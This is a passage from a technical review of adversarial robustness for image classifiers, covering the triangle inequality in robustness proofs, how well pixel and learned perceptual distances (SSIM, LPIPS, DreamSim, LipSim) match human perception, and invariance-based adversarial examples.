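The triangle inequality also connects detecting altered images with classifying them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust within ε can be turned into a classifier robust within ε/2. A robust detector labels the original image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. To classify an image z, the new classifier uses the detector's label for z if there is one. Otherwise it searches within ε/2 of z for an image that the detector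 accepts, and uses that image's label. If z is within ε/2 of the original, then by symmetry the original is within ε/2 of z, so the search finds at least one image. By the triangle inequality, any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector's label for that image is correct.

The search is far too slow to use, but the theorem helps test whether a claim is believable. At the time, the best classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were right about 79% of the time when attackers could change each pixel value by up to 4 steps out of 255. A detector robust 90% of the time within 8 steps would imply a classifier right 90% of the time within 4. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known.

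### Why well-separated classes allow robust classifiers

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues prove in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust within r.

To see why, let x belong to class A and let the attacker move it to x′, with d(x, x′) < r. By symmetry, x′ is less than r from a member of A, namely x. For any image b of another class,

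2r ≤ d(x, b) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, b) < r + d(x′, b),

so d(x′, b) > r. The nearest class to x′ is therefore still A. Yang and colleagues also include changes of exactly r, but an image could then be equally far from two classes, and no label would be right for both.

They measured the separation in four image datasets, using the largest change to any pixel value (L∞) as the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1.

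| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual budgets are all below half the separation, once a handful of duplicate or very noisy images are removed from the last two datasets. So there exists a classifier that is both accurate and robust on these images.

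Finding a robust classifier that also works on new images is much harder, because the nearest-class rule requires knowing every image in each class. Yang and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10 correctly classified only 52% of attacked test images. They blame training methods rather than a conflict between accuracy and robustness, while *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* stresses the amount of training data.

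### Images halfway between two others

Robustness within r can be possible even if two classes are closer than 2r. It is impossible only if some image lies within r of both classes, and the metric axioms do not guarantee that such an image exists. The image must exist if any two images have a third exactly halfway between them, a condition Dohmatob calls the midpoint property.

Under ordinary pixel distances such as L2 and L∞, any two images have a midpoint if pixel values can vary continuously. The kernel metric that Jäkel and colleagues derived from Shepard's law does not guarantee midpoints. With p = ½, stimuli at 0 and 2 on one attribute are 1.230 apart, so a midpoint would have to be 0.615 from each, but every stimulus is at least 1.124 from one of them. Perceived distance may also lack midpoints if it shows diminishing returns, as the colour experiments suggest, because a grey halfway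 between two others would then look more than half as far from each as they look from each other.

A metric matters for results that test whether two images' perturbation sets overlap by measuring the distance between the images. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) calculates the lowest possible error by treating two images as confusable if they are at most 2ε apart, where ε is the farthest an attacker can move an image. If an attacker can turn two images into the same image, symmetry and the triangle inequality guarantee that they are at most 2ε apart. The converse holds only if some image, such as a midpoint, lies within ε of both.

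Tramèr also states a converse, that for any metric, a classifier robust within ε/2 gives a detector robust within ε. The proof assumes that there is an image halfway between the original and the altered one. The claim fails for the metric that puts any two different images at distance 1. Under that metric, an accurate classifier is robust within 0.5, because no other image is that close. But no detector can be robust within 1, since the attacker can replace any cat with an unaltered dog, which the detector has to accept as a dog.

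### When the triangle inequality holds only roughly

Some dissimilarities break the triangle inequality but satisfy a relaxed version,

d(a, c) ≤ K [d(a, b) + d(b, c)],

for some constant K above 1. Squared Euclidean distance satisfies it with K = 2, because (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v².

If the triangle inequality holds only up to a factor K, the earlier proofs still work but give weaker guarantees. If x has a certified radius r, an image w within s of x′ satisfies d(x, w) ≤ K[d(x, x′) + s], which is at most r when s ≤ r/K − d(x, x′). With r = 1 and d(x, x′) = 0.2, the certified radius around x′ falls from 0.8 when K = 1 to 0.3 when K = 2. In the separation proof, the distance from x′ to another class is at least 2r/K − d(x, x′), so the robust radius falls from r to r/K. With K = 2, the proof no longer covers attacks of size between r/2 and r.

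The table gives the guaranteed radius for each of the earlier results. In the last column, d is squared Euclidean distance. The calculation takes square roots, applies the exact triangle inequality and squares the result.

| Result | Exact triangle inequality | Relaxed, K = 2 | Using square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of 1 carried to an image 0.2 away | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| Classes at least 2 apart | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
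| Prototypes at 0.3 (correct) and 1.1 (wrong) | 0.4 | none | 0.06 |
| Classifier built from a detector robust within 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Taking roots makes the prototype result hold, and it is never worse here because the attacker's choices stay the same if we also take the root of the budget.

Kumar and Goldstein apply the relaxed inequality to models that produce images. Their method runs the model on many randomly noised copies of the input and returns an output close to a large share of the others. They prove that, for a metric, a small change to the input moves the output by at most 3R, where R is a suitable radius computed from the samples. They treat LPIPS as a weighted sum of squared differences, so K is 2 and the limit rises to 10R. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) criticise this limit as far too loose. But most of the increase comes from squaring. Taking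 square roots first would still give a limit of 9R on the squared scale, because tripling a distance multiplies its square by nine.

Ghazanfari and colleagues give a robustness guarantee that doesn't require perceptual distance to satisfy the triangle inequality. They train a 1-Lipschitz network that maps each image to a unit vector, and define the perceptual distance between two images as 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. This distance is not a metric. But changing an image's pixels by a Euclidean distance of t moves its vector by at most t, so its perceptual distance to any other image also changes by at most t. The guarantee applies to perturbations whose size is measured in pixels rather than by how much they change the image's appearance.

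Turning a dissimilarity into a metric doesn't always help. The transformation 1 + u/(1 + u) makes any symmetric dissimilarity a metric, but it also makes the distance between any two different images fall between 1 and 2. If one image has a certified radius of 1.5, the triangle inequality implies a certified radius of 0.3 around an image 1.2 away. No other image is within 0.3 of that image, so the new radius adds nothing to the original guarantee.

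### A theorem about d is not a claim about perception

L∞ satisfies every metric axiom, so the separation theorem holds for it regardless of how people judge the similarity of ellipses and circles. A theorist can assume a metric space, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) does, without claiming that perceptual similarity is a metric. Psychology matters only when someone claims that images within ε of each other look alike to people or should have the same label.

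If we used people's ratings as d, violations of the axioms would affect the proofs too. Suppose people rate a cat picture and a dog picture as 5 apart, but rate some third image as only 1 from each. If these are the only cat and dog, the separation theorem would imply that some classifier is robust within 2.5. No such classifier exists, because an attacker could turn either picture into the third image with a change of size 1, and the classifier can give that image only one label.

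A guarantee for one distance may also give no protection under another. Voráček and Hein certified a prototype classifier for CIFAR-10 using the square-root form of LPIPS. It was provably right on 40.5% of images under attack, while an earlier network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to resist such attacks was right on at most 9.8%. But when attackers could instead change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the prototype classifier's accuracy fell to zero.

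### Many small steps

As with the grey patches, edits that nobody notices one at a time may add up to a visible change. The triangle inequality gives only an upper bound on the total. After ten edits of 0.1 each, the picture is at a distance of at most 1 from the original, but it may be much closer, because later edits can undo earlier ones.

If the triangle inequality fails, the distance between the first and last pictures in a series of small changes can exceed the sum of the distances between successive pictures. Under squared Euclidean distance, for example, a step of 0.1 has a Euclidean length of about 0.316. Ten such steps in a straight line have a length of about 3.16, so the squared distance from start to end is 10, although the steps sum to only 1. Whether or not the inequality holds, an attacker who stays within budget at every step can end up far outside it, so a defender has to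 compare the final picture with the original rather than with the previous version.

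## Do the distances used for adversarial images match what people see?

A guarantee about a distance d is relevant to perception only if images that are close under d also look alike. Researchers have used five main kinds of distance between images: pixel distances (such as L2), the Wasserstein distance, SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim. All five are symmetric, but several fail another metric axiom.

| Distance | Above zero for all different images? | Triangle inequality |
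|---|---|---|
| L0, L1, L2 and L∞ | yes | holds |
| Wasserstein | no | holds |
| 1 − SSIM | yes | can fail |
| LPIPS, as first published | not guaranteed | can fail |
| LPIPS, square-root form | not guaranteed | holds |
| DreamSim | not guaranteed | can fail |

### Pixel distances

L1, L2 and L∞ are Minkowski distances between lists of pixel values. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes. L0, the number of values that changed, satisfies the triangle inequality because a value that differs between images a and c must also differ between a and b or between b and c.

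Perception has had little influence on which of these distances researchers use. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the use of L∞ to the idea that digital sensors round off small changes. It calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because how large a change looks to a person also depends on how many pixels change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which used pixel distances. Of those 27, half did so because earlier papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that pixel distances match perception, and the rest gave no reason.

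Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, showed that L0, L1 and L2 can all put a handwritten digit closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself. Among digits other than 1, the closest pair of different digits under L1 was a 7 and a 9, which were 19.9 apart in L1 and 3.21 apart in L2. Changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an L1 distance of 235 and an L2 distance of 8.4, although people can usually still read the digit. L∞ puts the noisy copy closer, at 0.3 compared with 0.996 for the two different digits.

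Researchers still use pixel distances. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), for example, is about attacks measured by L1. It cites *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), an early test of pixel distances with human participants.

### Small pixel distance and similar appearance

Sharif and colleagues argued that a small pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look similar. To show that it isn't necessary, they used one photograph of a dog and one of a horse, both of which other researchers had slightly shifted and rotated. The altered pictures still looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

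To show that a small distance isn't sufficient, they asked 399 people online to label 25 small images each, choosing from ten labels. One group saw the originals, and another saw images altered to fool a neural network. A third group saw images about as far from the originals as the second group's, but altered to fool people too. The table gives the share of images people labelled correctly.

| Distance from the original | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
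|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 5% of pixels (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ of 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The evidence against L0 is strong. One of the researchers edited the digits in the last column by hand, changing 4.48% of pixels on average, compared with 4.90% for the digits that fooled only the network. The digits that people misread were therefore slightly closer to the originals in L0 distance. Rescaling the distance can't fix this, because it wouldn't change which digits are closer.

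The photographs are weaker evidence because the budgets were large. Laidlaw and colleagues later used an L2 budget of 1 and an L∞ budget of about 0.031 on the same set of photographs. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it might be impossible to fool people at smaller distances, although attacks on the network might then fail too. Sharif and colleagues also measured what people thought an image showed, which can stay the same even when a change is easy to see.

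### When people first notice a change

Sen and colleagues measured visibility directly. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change until they could just see it. Of the 68 online participants, 42 passed all four attention checks.

Eight of the ten kinds of change altered a fixed set of colour values, all by the same amount. If s values each change by a, the Minkowski distance is a·s^(1/p). Two changes with the same s should therefore become visible at the same a, whatever the value of p. They did not:

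- When 288 red values changed on the cat, the median a was 62 if they were scattered at random and 37 if they were around the eyes.
- When 288 scattered values changed on the panda, the median a was 57.5 if they were the red values of 288 pixels and 31 if they were all three colour values of 96 pixels.

Under every Minkowski distance, people also should not need a larger *a* when more values change. But on the panda, the median *a* was 6 when only a central square of 30,603 values changed and 9.5 when all 268,203 values in the picture changed. The researchers suspected that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

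These results are evidence against every pixel distance as a measure of visibility, even if the threshold can differ between photographs. However, they come from only three photographs, and people watched each change grow step by step, which may give different thresholds than comparing two finished pictures.

Sen and colleagues also looked for the best approximation and chose the Minkowski distance with p = 3. This conclusion is less secure. They divided each distance by the original picture's distance from a black one, then preferred the measure whose values varied least across the just-visible changes. If two such values were 0.1 and 0.2, their standard deviation would be 0.05. Squaring the distance would give 0.01 and 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the squared distance would score better even though it puts images in the same order.

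### Moving brightness around

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one histogram into another:

W(x, y) = min Σ γ(a, b) |a − b|,

where γ(a, b) is the amount moved from position a to position b, and the minimum is over all plans that turn the first histogram into the second. The triangle inequality holds because a plan from x to y and a plan from y to z together make a plan from x to z, and nothing has to travel farther than the length of its two trips.

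One way to apply this to images is to compare how often each brightness occurs. Two pictures with the same pixels in different places are then at distance zero, so the distance is only a pseudometric. The other way is to treat the brightness at each pixel as a pile of earth and move it to form the other picture. This requires both pictures to have the same total brightness, and if they are rescaled to match, a picture is at distance zero from a dimmer copy of itself.

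The second version handles small shifts much better than L2 does. The L2 distance is 1.41 whether a single white pixel on a black background moves one place or ten, while the Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first move and 10 for the second.

Sen and colleagues found that the Wasserstein distance did not match how visible the changes were either. In the cat picture, people noticed a change to a small rectangle at a far smaller distance than a change to the whole picture. But none of their ten changes moved anything, so they did not test the distance on the kind of change it handles best.

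### SSIM

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a product of two factors:

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁) / (μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] × [(2cov(x, y) + C₂) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness, σ the standard deviation, and cov the covariance, which is high if the two images get lighter and darker in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares patterns. Programs usually calculate SSIM in small windows and average the results. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM can be used as a measure of dissimilarity.

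Three plain grey patches with brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 show that 1 − SSIM can break the triangle inequality. The patches have no pattern, so the second factor of SSIM is 1. The dissimilarity is 0.20 between the first two patches and 0.08 between the last two, which add up to 0.28, but it is 0.40 between the first and the third.

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, proved that √(1 − S₁) is a metric on average brightness and √(1 − S₂) is a metric on patterns, where S₁ and S₂ are the factors of SSIM. With the square roots, the distances between the grey patches become 0.45, 0.28 and 0.63, which satisfy the triangle inequality. The combination √(2 − S₁ − S₂) is a metric on whole windows. On 1,700 distorted pictures, this metric correlated closely with SSIM (0.967) and agreed with people's quality ratings only slightly less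 well than SSIM did. SSIM's failure to satisfy the triangle inequality therefore has little to do with how well it matches people's judgements.

SSIM can distinguish images that pixel distances cannot. Hameed and György show two altered versions of a handwritten 3, one nearly unreadable and the other easy to read. Their distances from the original are almost the same under L1 (10.95 and 10.88), L2 (2.69 and 2.67) and L∞ (1.0 and 0.99). Their SSIM scores differ more, at 0.39 and 0.58.

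But SSIM can be badly wrong too. In an example from Sharif and colleagues, a portrait has an SSIM of 0.95 with a version showing another person's face, but only 0.87 with a noisy copy of itself. SSIM is also sensitive to small movements. The slightly transformed photograph of the horse scored just 0.36 against the original.

### LPIPS and DreamSim

LPIPS compares the responses of a neural network to two images. At each position in each layer, the network produces a list of responses, which LPIPS scales to length 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, weights the differences, squares them and adds them up. In slightly simplified notation, the formula that Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, give is

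LPIPS(x, y) = Σⱼ (1/Nⱼ) Σₖ |wⱼ · (uⱼₖ(x) − uⱼₖ(y))|²,

where uⱼₖ(x) is the scaled list at position k of layer j, Nⱼ is the number of positions in that layer, and wⱼ holds one weight for each response.

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between them. Without its weights, LPIPS is therefore a sum of cosine distances and, like cosine distance, can violate the triangle inequality.

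Laidlaw and colleagues use a version without the learned weights and take the square root of the total. If φ(x) collects all the scaled responses to x, each divided by √Nⱼ, the distance is

d(x, y) = |φ(x) − φ(y)|.

This is a Euclidean distance between lists of responses, so it obeys the triangle inequality. It is a pseudometric but may not be a metric, because two different images that produce the same responses would be at distance zero.

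Taking the square root doesn't change which of two images is closer, but it changes the distance values. A distance of 0.5 in the square-root form corresponds to 0.25 in the squared form with the same weights. Papers call both forms LPIPS, so a budget from one paper may set a quite different limit in another.

DreamSim, which Stephanie Fu and colleagues published in 2023, joins the outputs of three large vision networks into a single list f(x). The distance between two images is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their lists. This distance can therefore break the triangle inequality too, and its square root would again be a pseudometric.

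Learned distances predict people's choices better than the older measures do. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) compared several distances on 36,344 of the triplets that Zhang and colleagues had collected. LPIPS scored 69.8% for agreement with people, while L2 scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Guessing would score 50%. On the 12,227 triplets where everyone had chosen the same image, LPIPS scored 92.4%, and SSIM (80.8%) was only slightly better than L2 (79.7%).

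Most of the advantage comes from the networks themselves, since Zhang and colleagues found that the networks' responses predicted human judgements well even without the weights learned from people. Networks trained on other tasks, such as reassembling the pieces of a picture, did about as well as networks trained to name objects. An untrained network did much worse. A function fitted directly to the human judgements worked poorly on new kinds of distortion.

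### What triplet judgements leave open

Predicting triplet judgements well does not show that people's own dissimilarities form a metric. In the data behind LPIPS, the reference was always an undistorted patch and the other two patches were altered versions of it, so the data can't reveal an asymmetry. Nobody judged how far apart the two altered patches were, so the data can't test the triangle inequality either.

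LPIPS is symmetric because its formula subtracts and squares, which gives the same result whichever image comes first. The formula also guarantees the triangle inequality in the square-root form. If a developer multiplied every distance from an altered patch back to its original by ten, the new measure would agree with the same human judgements as before.

The judgements don't fix the size of a distance either, so two images at an LPIPS distance of 0.4 need not look twice as different as two at 0.2. To train LPIPS, Zhang and colleagues passed the two distances in each triplet to a second small network, which predicted people's choice. That network learned alongside LPIPS's weights, so it could compensate for many changes of scale. DreamSim's training rewards a set gap between the distances to the nearer and farther images, but its developers chose the size of that gap.

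Triplets also don't compare a change to a panda image with a change to a bus image, but setting a single budget for many images requires that kind of comparison. Same–different trials allow it because they show how often people notice each change.

### A budget measured in LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues ran such trials on adversarial images, using the procedure of Zhang and colleagues. The images came from seven kinds of attack, each at three strengths. Some attacks changed pixel values slightly, while others warped the picture, changed its colours or altered its JPEG compression. Participants gave about 14,000 answers for 2,800 pairs. They called identical pairs different only 4.1% of the time.

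For each attack, the researchers compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of people who noticed a difference. The correlation was 0.94 when they calculated LPIPS with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Even distances from an untrained network correlated better than L2 distances. This is good evidence that LPIPS can put different types of attack on a common scale. It is weaker evidence about individual images, because averaging hides pairs whose LPIPS distance doesn't match what people see. Stronger attacks should also be more visible and have greater distances, so including three strengths of each attack makes a high correlation easier to reach.

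The researchers then defined a neural perceptual threat model, in which an attacker may use any image within a set LPIPS distance of the original. Finding the most harmful image within this budget is difficult, because the allowed set has an irregular shape. One of their attacks takes many small steps. At each step it looks for the change δ that does most to make the classifier wrong, subject to

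|Jδ| ≤ η,

where J describes how much each response in φ changes when each pixel changes, and η limits the size of the step. Squaring |Jδ| gives δᵀJᵀJδ, so this is a local metric of the kind that Berardino and colleagues tested. They found that the deeper layers of a recognition network were poor at predicting which small changes people notice. An attacker might therefore find steps that are small in LPIPS but easy to see. A second attack, LPA, replaces the strict limit with a penalty for going over budget.

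The defence is a classifier trained on images that a faster version of LPA produced. The table compares it, on photographs from 100 classes, with classifiers trained against pixel attacks. The middle column counts a photograph only if the classifier withstood all five other attacks on it: L∞, L2, JPEG, warping and recolouring.

| Trained against | Accuracy on unaltered images | All five attacks | LPA |
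|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS attacks | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

The LPIPS classifier resisted the five attacks best, although it had trained on none of them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that attacks that are about equally visible have similar LPIPS distances but very different pixel distances, so an L2 bound would have to be enormous to cover them all. Under L∞ attack, the LPIPS classifier was right on only 45.0% of images, compared with 55.7% for the classifier trained against L∞. It also failed almost completely against LPA, so it was not robust within the threat model it was trained for.

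### Fooling the distance itself

Neural networks compute LPIPS and DreamSim, so an attacker can also target the distance itself. Ghildyal and Liu took triplets in which people had unanimously judged one image closer, and made tiny changes to that image. An attack succeeded if the distance then ranked the image as farther away. The table gives the results for triplets that each distance had ranked correctly before the attack. It includes DISTS, a learned distance designed to tolerate small differences in structure and texture.

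| Distance | Correct before the attack | Flipped by small changes to many pixels | Flipped by changing one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

Many pixels changed by less than 4 steps out of 255 for each value. The researchers checked by eye that people would not notice the changes, but did not run a separate experiment. Before the attack, LPIPS agreed with people more often than L2 did, but it was much easier to fool. The triangle inequality gives L2 some protection, because a change of L2 size t can alter an image's L2 distance to any other image by at most t. LPIPS distances have no comparably small limit when the change is measured in pixels.

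Attacks can also transfer from one distance to another. Ghildyal and Liu fooled LPIPS with 2,726 slightly warped images, then added small pixel changes to them. Without further adjustment, these images flipped 21% of DISTS's correct rankings and 9% of L2's.

In these attacks, the distance is too large for a change that people can hardly see. A threat model based on that distance would exclude the change, so a classifier could pass the test and still fail on an image that looks unaltered. The opposite error, a small distance for an obvious change, would let visible alterations into the threat model, which is a good reason for the caution in *RAID* about low LPIPS scores.

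Ghazanfari and colleagues demonstrated the first error on photographs. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.05 and pushed nearly every image to an LPIPS distance above 0.5 from its original, a level at which they expected people to see a difference. They considered the changes nearly imperceptible but did not test this on people. Their limit of 0.05 is about 13 steps out of 255, more than the 8 that many studies allow.

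Their remedy, R-LPIPS, relearns the LPIPS weights while an attacker keeps altering one of the two patches being compared. The table shows agreement with people before and after an attack of up to 8 steps on one patch.

| Source of the patches | LPIPS before | LPIPS after | R-LPIPS before | R-LPIPS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortions, such as blur | 74.6% | 64.2% | 70.9% | 66.3% |
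| Distortions made by neural networks | 83.5% | 70.0% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| Programs that sharpen small images | 71.4% | 58.9% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| Programs that add colour | 65.5% | 58.7% | 65.6% | 58.0% |

R-LPIPS is somewhat more stable for the first three sources and no better for the last. The researchers also used it to attack a classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained with LPIPS. On small photographs, the classifier's accuracy was 9.8% under LPA and 0.2% when R-LPIPS replaced LPIPS in the same attack. Both attacks had a budget of 0.5, but R-LPIPS assigns many pixel changes a smaller distance than LPIPS does, so the second attack may have been allowed larger changes. The result therefore does not show that the second attack was stronger when the changes were equally visible.

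### A distance with a guarantee

DreamSim is even easier to fool. In their work on LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues altered the reference image in triplets from NIGHT, the set of human judgements used to tune DreamSim. The table shows agreement with people as the L2 size of the attack increases.

| Distance | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
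| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

These are very small changes. An L2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each colour value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

LipSim uses a 1-Lipschitz network trained to imitate DreamSim. Suppose people find image a closer than image b to the reference x, and LipSim agrees. Because every output f has length 1, the gap between the two distances is

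d(x, b) − d(x, a) = f(x) · (f(a) − f(b)).

A change to x of L2 size t moves f(x) by at most t, so the gap shrinks by at most t·|f(a) − f(b)|. The ranking can't reverse if t is less than the gap divided by |f(a) − f(b)|. For example, if the gap is 0.2 and |f(a) − f(b)| is 0.5, no change smaller than 0.4 can reverse the ranking.

The guarantee reduces accuracy somewhat. LipSim imitates DreamSim, and the version with the strongest guarantees for the largest changes tested agreed with people on 82.9% of triplets when there was no attack. It ranked correctly, and provably kept in order, 66.4% of triplets for changes of up to 0.14, 44.9% for up to 0.28 and 23.5% for up to 0.42. Actual attacks did less damage than these figures allow, because the guarantee must also cover attacks that nobody has found.

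Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked single images with changes of L2 size 1. The average DreamSim distance from the original rose to about 0.6, which DreamSim also gives to pairs of plainly different pictures. LipSim's distances stayed close to zero, partly because its output changes slowly as the image changes, which also tends to make distances between different pictures smaller. The rankings are therefore better evidence than the raw distances.

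## Does staying close to the original guarantee that people see the same thing?

The standard definition of an adversarial example assumes that people would give the same label to every image within the perturbation budget. If they wouldn't, a model may be right to change its answer and wrong to keep it.

### When the picture changes and the answer doesn't

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues named the second kind of error an invariance-based adversarial example. Let f(x) be the model's answer for an input x, O(x) the true label, which in practice comes from people, and x′ a perturbed version of x. In an ordinary adversarial example, the model's answer changes although the true label stays the same (f(x′) ≠ f(x), O(x′) = O(x)). In an invariance-based adversarial example, the model's answer stays the same although the true label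 changes (f(x′) = f(x), O(x′) ≠ O(x)).

To make such images, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It turns a photograph's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers but uses only 1,000 of them, one per class, to choose a label. The researchers combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same class probabilities as the first.

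An earlier definition of the attack set no limit on how far the picture could move. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) object in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this makes the attack trivial, since an attacker who starts from an 8 can submit some other digit that the model mistakes for an 8. They therefore added the usual condition that the distance between the original picture x and the changed picture x′ be at most ε, or d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

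They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found the closest example of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. The table shows how often at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| Budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
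|---|---|---|
| L0 (about 26 of 784 pixels) | 55% | – |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Other researchers had proved that one network was right on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 alterations of that size, this network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it defines the right answer as the original label, even when people no longer see that digit.

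These results also limit what we can conclude from Yang and colleagues' separation measurements. The measurements imply that some classifier is accurate and robust on MNIST within a distance of about 0.369, yet people changed their label for a fifth of the program's alterations at 0.3. The measurements cover only the dataset's digits, which are centred and straightened and include few of the in-between shapes that an attacker can draw.

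### Why a larger budget can make a model worse

For an image x, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently. A model that gives the same label to every image within some distance greater than ε* of x must be wrong about that nearest image. A model that is robust only within ε* may still fail on images farther away that people label the same as x.

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this conflict with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the photograph by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model whose output stays the same under every change of that size will give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch.

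A distance would avoid the conflict if it always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. With one labelled example of each class, we could give any new image the label of its nearest example and always be right. A distance that is 0 within a class and 1 between classes has the required property, but computing it requires already knowing the labels.

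The conflict appeared in trained networks too. Among alterations that changed people's labels, an undefended network matched the new labels on 33% at a perturbation limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. A network trained to resist L∞ attacks of up to 0.3 matched them on 0% and 16% at the same limits. Training on shifted and rotated digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against large attacks still did worse than the undefended one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported no known method that improved resistance to these examples while preserving resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

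An L∞ budget of 0.3 is about 77 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usual for small photographs. But even 8 steps may be enough to change what people see. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that correctly classified 74% of CIFAR-10 images attacked within the 8-step budget. They projected that accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power they used. They then showed people images that had fooled the network, and estimated that human accuracy on attacked images would also be about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fitted their labels.

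That estimate comes from a small study, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so people can see little detail in them. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases at 8 steps on CIFAR-100, a related set with 100 classes. Most people saw an altered house as a road, and an altered sea as a mountain.

### Can small changes mislead people?

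In these cases the researchers treat people's answers as the truth, so people can't be wrong. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues needed a different standard to test whether people can be fooled (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018). They compared people's answers after a glimpse of an altered photograph with the label of the original, which people would generally still give the altered version if they had unlimited time.

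*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, changing colour values by up to 32 steps. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The paper reports that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped pattern.

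The changes were large enough to notice, so they may have hidden useful parts of the animal. When people had unlimited time, they still confused cats and dogs in 13.5% of trials, compared with 8.9% for the flipped pattern. Hidden parts are a harder explanation to apply to another test by Elsayed and colleagues. They altered a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards either cat or dog, and people who had to choose one of the two picked the intended animal more often than chance.

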